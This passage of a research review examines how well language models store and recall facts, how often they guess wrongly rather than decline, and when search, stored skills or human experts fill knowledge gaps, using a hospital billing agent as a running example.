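Combining these results gives five profiles. Take the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, which a model might handle in any of these ways:

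- **Direct recall.** It completes the passage with "the Boardwalk", and without thinking it can say both where Oasis first played and which band first played there.
- **Recall with thinking.** It completes the passage but, when asked directly, names the wrong club or the wrong band. If it first writes about the band's early days in Manchester, it gets all four questions right.
- **Recall failure.** It completes the passage, but even with thinking it fails at least one of the four questions.
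- **Inference without encoding.** It cannot complete the passage, but it reasons that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club for new bands. The answer is right, though the same reasoning would have produced it if the band had started somewhere else.
- **Encoding failure.** It cannot complete the passage, and thinking does not lead it to the answer.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
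|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

*Share of Wikipedia facts with each profile, from Calderon and colleagues. Gemma 3 27B is a much smaller open model. Columns may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

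GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-5, had encoded only 92%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. (The paper's introduction gives these shares as 25–33%, but its detailed results support the higher figures.) With thinking, the shares fell to 11% and 12%. Thinking enabled the models trained to think before answering to recall 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

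Making a model larger mainly improves storage. In the Gemma 3 family, increasing the size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts the model failed to store from 85% to 23%. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, because the larger model had stored many facts that it still could not produce.

### Popular and rare facts

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of five points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones, which narrowed the gap to 12.5 points.

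By these figures, Gemini 3 Pro had not encoded five or six out of 100 rare facts. It failed to recall about 35 that it had encoded, or about 16 when it used thinking. So even with thinking, recall failures were nearly three times as common as missing facts.

Both kinds of failure have plausible explanations. As Badhe and colleagues explain, each mention of a fact in training changes the model's parameters slightly. A rare fact produces few changes, and later training text can overwrite them, so the model may never store it. Even if the model does store the fact, it can fail to recall it when writing an answer. Many systems rule out the least likely next words to keep the text coherent, and the correct word for a rare fact may be one of them.

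The strict test for knowing a fact makes recall look somewhat worse than it would be in ordinary use. Among the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it answered both forward questions for 83%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. An agent usually needs a fact in one direction, so it would fail to recall facts less often than the headline figures suggest. The passage may also help a model guess a fact it hasn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

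Rewording a question is unlikely to help an agent. The study found no significant difference between formal and conversational versions in any of 104 statistical tests. The answer format mattered more. Reverse questions were no harder than forward ones when they were multiple-choice, so a model that cannot name the band may still recognise it in a list.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking helps models answer questions such as where a band first played, which is surprising because nobody can work out the answer by logic alone. It seems mostly to help models retrieve facts they have already stored, rather than infer the answer from other facts, because it recovered fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Luck does not seem to be the main reason either. Thinking makes a model's answers more varied, so one of them may happen to be right, but that would also make the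 answers less consistent. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think gave the right answer more reliably. Gemma 3 models did become less consistent when a prompt told them to reason step by step, so the benefit may depend on training.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts and found two mechanisms. The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. In one example, the model gave the wrong year for a scientist's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but gave the right year after the filler. Very long filler lowered accuracy again, and filler never matched real reasoning.

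The other mechanism is priming, in which related facts make the right one easier to retrieve. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name. With thinking switched on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct one. Gekhman and colleagues extracted facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This short list of facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

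Priming can also mislead a model, because it may invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts with a search-enabled model. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 41% of the time when all the related facts were correct, and 26% of the time when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Hard questions probably cause both kinds of error, but a gap remained between attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts with correct related facts would raise accuracy by about three percentage points on each set. An agent that can search would have little use for this method, since it could look up the answer instead of checking its reasoning.

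Some of today's recall failures may disappear without larger models or outside help. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. It found that by default the models don't recall facts as well as they can, and that further training improved their recall.

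### What an agent can do about each failure

An agent cannot run the encoding test on a fact it needs, because the test requires the source passage and the correct answer. But it can try thinking, and if it still doesn't know the fact, the fact is more likely to be one it never encoded. GPT-5 had not encoded about 12% of the facts it could not recall directly, and about 25% of those it still didn't know after thinking. This only helps an agent that can tell it still lacks the answer.

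In practice, a stored fact that a model cannot recall even after thinking is the same as a missing one. If the billing agent's model still cannot recall the manual's paragraph on blank fields, the agent needs an outside source whether or not the model stored that paragraph.

Every fact in the study comes from Wikipedia, so an agent with web access could look it up instead of asking a person. These results are a good reason to let agents think and search, but little reason to interrupt an expert. The case for asking people depends more on facts that are much harder to find.

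### Facts rarer than Wikipedia's

The rare facts in the Wikipedia study are still fairly prominent, since each comes from a page with an introduction of at least 50 words. Calderon and colleagues also discarded any question for which a model with Google Search found several answers or asked for clarification. Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, lists about 426,000 rivers, and fewer than 10% have a page in the English Wikipedia, according to Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*. Near-complete encoding of Wikipedia is therefore weak evidence of what models have stored from a regional water authority's reports or an old software library's manual.

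Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 and two small models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They split each answer into individual claims and had another model check them against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 74–88% of GPT-5's claims about the most popular subjects, depending on the category, and 50–63% of its claims about the rarest. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, because pages on obscure subjects leave a lot out. A separate check of river lengths against Wikidata avoids much of this problem. GPT-5's typical error was about 50 km for the most popular rivers and about 100 km for the rarest, even though the popular rivers are generally longer.

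A model may cover fewer facts about rare subjects without making less accurate statements about them. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 covered 47% of the reference facts about the best-documented subjects and 34% of those about the least documented. Its statements were slightly more accurate for the least-documented subjects, at 69% against 62%. It seems to have said less about them instead of inventing more. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on rare subjects in both coverage and accuracy. For an agent, leaving out a fact is usually safer than inventing one, but the agent still lacks the fact.

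Thinking appears to lose its value for the most obscure facts. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking and found that the average gain was largest for moderately obscure facts and vanished for the rarest. In *Think Before You Link* (2026), models had to match names in several languages to the right database entries. Reasoning without search had no significant effect on rare entities. Search access raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score by 3.8 points on the whole test and by 18.8 points on entities with sparse database entries. Models this small store relatively little, so there may have been no stored facts for thinking to recover.

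The same work found that page views understate how rare a subject is, and that sparse database entries and few Wikipedia translations are better signs of difficulty. Calderon and colleagues used page views to select their rare facts, which is another reason not to extend their encoding figures to the rarest facts.

Missing facts also spoil reasoning that would otherwise be sound. In *CoLoTa*, Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) rewrote 3,300 common-sense questions and claims to be about obscure subjects. Models could easily work out whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand might have met while both were president, but when asked the same kind of question about two little-known council members, they invented facts and made more reasoning errors. The models were older ones, such as OpenAI's o1, but an agent faces the same problem whenever its plan depends on a fact that its model lacks.

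There is less evidence from specialist fields, and it is harder to interpret. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study, MIMIC-RD, in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt listed the relevant signs. They also report that models that do well on standard bar exams often hallucinate about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. Neither finding shows whether the models lacked the facts or had stored them but failed to recall them. A model may miss a rare disease because it never learned the signs, because it cannot recall them, or because it weighs them badly.

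Calderon and colleagues suggest that others could apply their method to specialist collections, and say that testing one frontier model on their full set costs about $500. A hospital could use the method to check what a model has stored from its billing software's public manuals. The method could not test whether a model knows the insurer's rounding arrangement, because nobody ever wrote a passage about it for the model to complete.

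## How often current models guess wrongly instead of declining

The leading models now differ much more in how often they guess when they don't know a fact than in how much they know. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a test that measures both. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and updates the results as new models come out.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

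The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then reworded or discarded any that were ambiguous or depended on one particular page, such as a question about when the Python 3.13 manual was last changed. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tested them on models from many developers to make sure they were hard. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

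Models take the test without search or any other tool. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident and to treat declining as better than being wrong. Another model then sorts each response into one of four groups. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A response that the model would need to check a table counts as not attempting the question.

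If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three measures are:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model scores above zero only if it is right more often than wrong. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 in November 2025.

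The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it either answers wrongly or declines. This can differ greatly from the share of its answers that are false. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets nine wrong and declines one has a hallucination rate of 90%, although only 9% of its answers are false. If another model gets 10 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 60, its hallucination rate is 33%, but three quarters of its answers are false.

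### From November 2025 to November 2026

When the test came out, only three models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By spring 2026, the technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate was 36%.

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 48. Claude Fable 5.1 was third with 46 but had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

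Fable 5.1 answered 68% of all questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly. If Carbon's accuracy is c, its share of wrong answers is 0.11 × (1 − c). Its net score of 54 means that c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54, so c is about 59%. Carbon therefore answered about 5% of questions wrongly and left about 37% without a full answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
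|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | *31%* | *33%* | 4.8 | 48% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | *49%* | *12%* | *−10* | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | *37%* | *6%* | *20* | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (November 2026) | 68% | *22%* | *10%* | 46 | *69%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | *59%* | *5%* | *37%* | 54 | 11% |

*Figures in italics are derived from rounded published ones, so rows may not add up to exactly 100%. The November 2026 rows come from version 1.1 of the test.*

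Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original, so the rise in the best score from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the improvement. Memorising the published questions does not explain the rise. Artificial Analysis has kept the other questions private, and across 86 models the average net score on the published and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

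Models have improved in two ways, by answering more questions correctly and by declining more often when they can't. GPT-5.5 was wrong less often than GPT-5 because it answered more questions correctly, even though it had a higher hallucination rate, meaning that it guessed slightly more often when it didn't have the right answer. Carbon makes few errors mainly because it declines to answer. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon but still guesses wrongly on about two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right, despite being instructed not to guess. Argon is even less likely to guess. It was not among the top three by net score, so it cannot have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

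General ability has been a poor guide to whether a model will decline rather than guess. In the first round of results, Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, had a better net score than several newer and generally stronger models because it guessed less. Rankings also varied by subject. According to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health. A hospital choosing a model for its billing agent would learn more from the software and business scores than from the overall ranking.

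### Why declining gives an agent occasions to ask

When a model declines instead of guessing, the agent's software can detect that something is missing and start a search or ask a person. Carbon therefore creates many more opportunities for consultation than Fable 5.1, which tends to guess when Carbon would decline.

Suppose that an agent asks an expert whenever its model gives a partial answer or none, and that the expert is always right. On 100 questions as hard as these, an agent using Fable 5.1 would ask about 10 times and still be wrong on 22. An agent using Carbon would ask about 37 times and be wrong on five. The Carbon agent would ask about 27 more questions and make 17 fewer mistakes, or roughly three extra questions for every two mistakes avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the mistakes would be.

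The true number of occasions would be somewhat lower, because partial answers often give no sign of being incomplete. For example, a model that gives the heating value of coke as 25 shows no apparent doubt. Without an expert or a search tool, Fable 5.1 answers about nine more questions in every hundred correctly, an advantage that doesn't show in the net score.

### Longer answers, with and without search

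In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversations about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. They wrote 950 opening questions and had another language model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looked up a sample of the claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist, its details were wrong, or it did not support the claim. For programming, the judge measured the share of responses that contained an invented package, import or function.

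| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2, thinking | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

*Hallucination rates from Fan and colleagues. Here the rate is a share of all the claims or responses that the judge checked, unlike in AA-Omniscience.*

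Web search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming.

Search was much better at preventing bad references than at preventing unsupported claims. On research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell with search from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Even with search, the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A better browsing tool might fix much of this problem, so the unsupported claims aren't a strong argument for asking a person.

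These rates also overstate how often the models said something false, because a true statement counts as hallucinated if the model attaches it to the wrong source. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with two human annotators on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Differences of two or three points between models therefore mean little. Both developers have since released stronger models.

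Thinking helped GPT-5.2, but more thinking did not reliably help further. Opus 4.5's rate on legal cases was about 45% at both high and medium effort, and only slightly higher at low effort. With more effort, models tended to write longer answers with more claims and references, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, because the model reads its own earlier answers each time it replies. In the programming conversations, however, the hallucination rate fell over time, apparently because the requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

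Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on when models decline. They asked 350 short questions, some about artworks and research papers they had made up, and others about real but obscure ones, such as paintings by little-known artists in local galleries. Models more often declined questions about the made-up items and guessed at those about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because the training data contains nothing about an invented title but just enough about an obscure one to give a guess some chance of being right.

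If they are right, an agent is most likely to guess when it half recognises a subject. The library's option for blank fields fits this description, since the model has probably read about the library many times and about the option once, if at all. Encouragingly, GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often with thinking than without it, especially on obscure subjects, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern.

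### Invented references are becoming rare

Results about language models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend line to each effect and called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. They found that 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger.

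One expired finding concerns invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the study, describes the rate for the leading models as at or approaching zero. Some other models still invent references, but a finding can count as expired even if the effect remains strong in a few models.

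This seems to conflict with HalluHard, where between a quarter and two fifths of claims on research questions had bad references when the models could not search. But HalluHard tested older models on a harder task. A model writing a literature review can choose works it knows well, whereas Fan and colleagues based half their research questions on papers with only 5 to 30 citations. They also counted a reference as bad if it cited a real work with the wrong details.

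Hallucinations in niche fields and invented names of software packages are becoming less common, but they still occur, and the trends don't show that they will disappear. These errors matter more for consultation than errors in literature reviews do, because they arise where little written material exists or where an agent has to get an exact name right.

### What closed-book questions leave out

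Models answer AA-Omniscience's questions from memory, but all the answers come from publications, so an agent with web access could look many of them up. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory on Google's FACTS benchmark and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6%. On the part of the benchmark that allowed search, they scored 83.8% and 73.2%, a gap of about 11 points instead of 46. A model that knows relatively little can therefore still be a good basis for an agent that searches.

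A test question also identifies the exact fact the model needs and invites it to decline, while real work seldom does either. The billing agent has to notice that its code depends on how the library treats blank fields, or it will guess without considering the question. Even in conversation, Fan and colleagues found that models declined much less in long, open-ended answers than in short ones, so an agent may well decline less often than its AA-Omniscience results suggest.

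Scores for single questions also don't show how errors add up over a task. If a task depends on five facts as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, and the model's chances on each are independent, Fable 5.1 would get at least one wrong in about 71% of such tasks, and Carbon in a little over 20%. Carbon would also fail to give a full answer at least once in about 90% of them, so it would rarely finish without searching or getting help. Most tasks depend on easier facts than these, but one wrong fact can spoil the result.

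Some newer tests grade finished work instead of separate answers. Artificial Analysis runs one with the legal AI company Harvey, in which agents carry out 120 legal tasks from 24 practice areas. Graders check each document the agents produce against the source files. A document that contains a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

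## What a person can supply that search, longer reasoning or another model cannot

An agent has a good reason to interrupt a person only if no easier source would supply what it lacks. In the hospital example, a search should find the manual's paragraph on blank fields, and a clerk's note about the insurer's rounding arrangement would save later agents from asking. Only the manager can decide about the old invoices, although a written policy could record that decision in advance.

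| Remedy | Library's blank-field option | Insurer's rounding arrangement | Old invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Only if the model stored the manual's paragraph | No | No |
| Searching documents and the web | Yes, if the search finds the manual | No, although paid claims may reveal the rule | Only if a written policy covers them |
| A stronger model | Possibly | No | No |
| Notes from an earlier talk with experts | Yes, but the manual already exists | Yes, until the arrangement changes | Only if the manager has set a policy |
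| Asking a person | Yes, but usually at a needless cost | Yes, if a clerk remembers | Yes, if the person is the manager |

*Which remedies can close each gap in the hospital example.*

### How far search and stronger models go

Search helps a lot when a model lacks a published fact. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested models on questions that they could not answer from memory. With search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast answered 83% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59%. Without it, the models answered 19–39% correctly, largely because they often declined to answer. Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained little or nothing from search. Haiku sometimes searched and then declined, which may partly reflect the test software.

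*WildSEEK* (2026) seems to point the other way. Switching search on barely changed how factual the models' answers were, raising GPT-5.4's score by 0.006 and lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.026. But search can't add much when a model already knows the answer. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, models were right at least 98.5% of the time without searching on questions they could answer from memory. If most of WildSEEK's questions could also be answered from memory, the two results are compatible.

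Facts that change quickly are harder to find. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 had the highest overall accuracy with search, at 70.1%, and no model scored above 56.2% on the hardest set of questions. GPT-5.4 also did much worse with other companies' search tools than with its own, so some errors come from the tools.

Systems that search for answers can also struggle with rare subjects. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about pictures by consulting Wikipedia and Wikidata. It was right 74.3% of the time when the subject's page drew more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% of the time when the page drew fewer than 100. Annotators reviewed 1,200 of its failures. The subject was missing from the collection it searched in 26% of them, the system failed to find a passage that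 was there in another 12%, and it found the right passage but still gave a wrong answer in 8%.

*With Argus Eyes* (2026) explains why a search can miss a document that exists. Many search systems match questions to documents by meaning, which they learn to do mainly from common subjects. On simple questions about rare subjects, these systems do far worse than older software that matches keywords. An agent that knows the exact name of the library option may therefore get better results by searching for it.

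The models tested on HalluHard also often cited sources that did not support their claims, even with search. Most of these failures are reasons to improve search tools before consulting a programmer, because somebody has already published the answer.

A stronger model can also help with published facts. In *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 covered nearly four times as many reference facts about the least-documented subjects as the weaker Llama 4 Scout. But no public text mentions the hospital's telephone agreement. In *Knowledge Activation*, a study of how Yahoo equips its coding agents, Bakal (2026) argues that more training on public text cannot give a model knowledge that is private to an organisation.

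Another model can supply only what it has learned or can work out. *Learning by Doing* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt tasks from a banking benchmark, then turned its successful attempts into instructions for other models. With these instructions, those models' success rates rose from 13–46% to 22–53%. Opus 5.5 itself succeeded 57% of the time, so a hospital that copied this approach would still need another source for whatever its best model could not work out.

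### Tacit, private and local knowledge

Knowledge is private if it exists in records that only certain people or systems may open, such as the hospital's claim files. A model cannot have learned their contents from public text, but an agent can read the files if it is given access.

Knowledge is local if it holds only for a particular organisation, client or period. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), a study of workers' willingness to share expertise with AI, describes it as "knowledge specific to firms, clients, and moments in time". Local knowledge can be written down in full, as in a staff handbook.

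*LAIbor Economics* (Autor, 2026) defines explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, as fully specified rules and procedures. Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell separates what people can do from what they can say. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a similar distinction in 1945, between "knowing how" and "knowing that". *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies Ryle's distinction to office work, where people may know how to do a task without being able to state everything it involves.

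Knowledge can be tacit or local without being both. Knowing how to calm an angry caller is tacit but not local, since it is useful in any office. The rounding arrangement is local but barely tacit. A clerk's sense of which claims the insurer will reject is both tacit and local.

Sundaresan (2026), in *Hivemind*, uses a finer division of tacit knowledge by the sociologist Harry Collins. Relational knowledge arises in people's work and dealings with each other, somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as a nurse's feel for a vein, and collective knowledge belongs to a group. Sundaresan argues that software that records people's work can begin to capture only the relational kind. The telephone agreement is relational, so it is one of the easier cases for an agent to learn about if somebody mentions it.

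### Coding agents and unwritten rules

An agent can fail because of unwritten rules even when it can read every file in a project. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on a benchmark drawn from 25 specialised software projects. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it completed 19.1% of the tasks. Giving it the source code of every function that the correct solution relied on raised its success rate by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. Having it explore the project and summarise what it learned about those functions raised the rate by only 4.8% in relative terms.

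In one task, the agent had to set up a system that searches a project's documents and answers questions about them. Its code ran without errors but failed every test, because it broke two rules that the project follows but never states:

- The project puts each user's question into a fixed template before turning it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The stored passages need the same template, or questions and passages won't match properly. The agent left it out.
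- Other parts of the project look up their language model in a shared register, so any new component has to add its model there. The agent didn't, and those parts silently switched to a default model.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge is hard for agents to acquire for three reasons. It comes to light only when someone does the work, it is spread across connected parts of a project, and agents do not detect that they lack it. In the search task, the agent never searched for either rule, and its reasoning showed no sign that anything might be missing.

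Their system, PRAXIS, therefore makes the agent practise:

1. It picks important functions in the project, deletes their code and has the agent rewrite each one from a description.
2. It runs the original and the new version on the same inputs and shows the agent any differences. The agent can revise its code up to three times, after which it sees the original.
3. The agent writes notes on what it learned. Each note contains a rule, the situation in which it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
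4. PRAXIS attaches each note to the function it came from, on a graph that links functions which call each other or share data. It copies relevant notes to functions up to four links away.
5. In later tasks, whenever the agent opens or edits a function, PRAXIS shows it the notes attached there that have a confidence of at least 0.7.

The last step matters because it doesn't require the agent to know that anything is missing. When several notes contain the same rule, PRAXIS merges them and sets the new confidence to 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…, so two notes with a confidence of 0.7 each become one with 0.91. This formula treats the notes as independent evidence, which is a generous assumption when the same model wrote both.

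The agent completed 32.1% of the tasks with PRAXIS, compared with 27.5% for the best rival system. The published percentages imply 131 tasks, of which the agent solved 42 with PRAXIS and the rival solved 36. When the notes came from reading the code instead of practising on it, the agent's success rate fell to 27.5%, the same as the rival's.

The results for other models suggest that general ability is a poor substitute for knowing a project's rules. GPT-5.5 completed 16.0% of the tasks with OpenHands alone, fewer than DeepSeek-V3.2, but 42.7% with PRAXIS. The gain was much smaller for Qwen3.6-Plus, which went from 26.0% to 27.5%, a difference of two tasks.

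This is good evidence that agents that read and search fail on unwritten rules, but it is weaker evidence for asking people, because nobody consulted a developer. The original code exposed the agent's mistakes, and both rules in the search task were implicit in code that the agent could have read. A billing agent could similarly practise on years of paid claims by predicting what the insurer paid, comparing the prediction with the actual payment, and looking for a rule that explains the difference. That would not work for an agreement that a clerk made last week, before the insurer had paid any claims under it.

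### Hallucination as a missing decision model

Some expert judgments leave no record for a language model to learn from. In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025, revised 2026) argue that a language model hallucinates in such cases because it lacks the expert's decision model, meaning the rule that turns the facts of a case into a verdict. Retrieval cannot supply this rule because no document contains it. They propose reconstructing it from the expert's verdicts on a small number of well-chosen cases.

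Kovalerchuk and Fegley's main example is a research team deciding whether to apply for a grant. The decision depends on seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the project fits the funder's call, whether the team is ready and whether it has partners. Seven questions give 2^7 = 128 possible cases, too many to ask about one by one. They reduce the number by assuming that the decision is monotone, meaning that improving one factor can never turn a yes into a no.

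Each verdict then settles other cases too. Suppose the expert rejects a project that has everything except a good fit with the call. Every other project with a poor fit is equally bad or worse, so this verdict settles 64 cases. In the worked example, four verdicts settle 83 of the 128 cases, and further questions can be limited to the remaining 45.

Kovalerchuk and Fegley also warn that a low overall error rate can hide serious mistakes. If an expert would accept only three of the 128 cases and a language model rejects all 128, the model is wrong in about 2% of cases but misses every project worth pursuing. Their own error estimates compare invented decision rules with each other, so they illustrate possible mistakes but don't measure how often real models make them.

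The method depends on monotonicity, which fails when more of something stops being better, as with the dose of a drug. It also depends on the expert and the language model listing the right factors at the start. When both conditions hold, the finished rule can decide any case within its scope without the expert. If a few good questions can capture an expert's judgment permanently, the need to consult people during tasks may be only temporary.

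### The case for storing what experts know

A model might describe an expert's methods better than the expert can. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared two guides to answering pupils' mistakes in mathematics. One was a three-step framework that earlier researchers had written after interviewing four expert tutors. GPT-4o wrote the other after reading 320 tutoring conversations, each with a reply from a novice and one from an expert.

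GPT-4o used each guide to reply to pupils' mistakes in 122 new conversations, then rated the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human-sounding they were. Replies based on its own guide scored on average 0.246 points higher than those based on the interview guide, and 0.675 points higher than the experts' actual replies.

In a second experiment, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics wrote replies after seeing one of several guides or none. Those who saw the guide from the conversations scored 0.517 points closer to the experts than those who saw the guide from the interviews.

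These differences are real but provide little evidence about expertise in mathematics teaching. The guide from the conversations mainly made replies more caring, for example through its advice that tutors acknowledge the pupil's effort first. Its advantage in usefulness over the interview guide was not statistically significant in either experiment. General teaching tips from two university websites did about as well overall, although they produced less useful replies.

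Format may explain part of the result, because GPT-4o's lead was no longer significant when it had to fit its guide into three steps, as in the interview guide. The scoring is another weakness. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of experienced tutors fairly well overall (rank correlation 0.71) but less well for usefulness (0.54).

Even so, the method might suit the clerk who can tell which claims an insurer will reject but can't explain how. A log of the clerk's past decisions could reveal more than an interview. The log would be less useful for learning about the rounding arrangement, which the clerk can state.

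Companies already store such knowledge as "agent skills", folders of instructions, examples and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for them. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested these skills on 87 tasks with three agents. Skills that people had prepared raised success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points. When the agents wrote their own skills beforehand, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) also found that skills written by people helped every agent, though the agents' own skills helped somewhat too in that study.

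Agents do better when they can improve their skills over repeated attempts. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which tested agents on investment tasks, found that self-written skills usually failed to help in a single attempt, but suggested that testing and correcting them over time might change this. *Skill∞* (2026) supports that idea with a system that repeatedly refined its own skills. It reached a success rate of 60.7% on SkillsBench, against 56.4% with skills supplied by people and 45.5% with no skills. The skills supplied by people still did better in three of the eight subject areas.

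Stored knowledge also seems to help in practice, although the evidence is mostly indirect. Bakal surveyed 67 engineers at Yahoo, where agents can use 87 skills that describe the company's procedures. The engineers estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week, but this does not show whether the agents made fewer mistakes.

Simpler instruction files have a mixed record, so writing something down does not guarantee that an agent will use it well. According to Bakal, Liu and colleagues found that such files cut agents' running time by 28%, while Gloaguen and colleagues found that they lowered success rates and raised costs by more than 20%.

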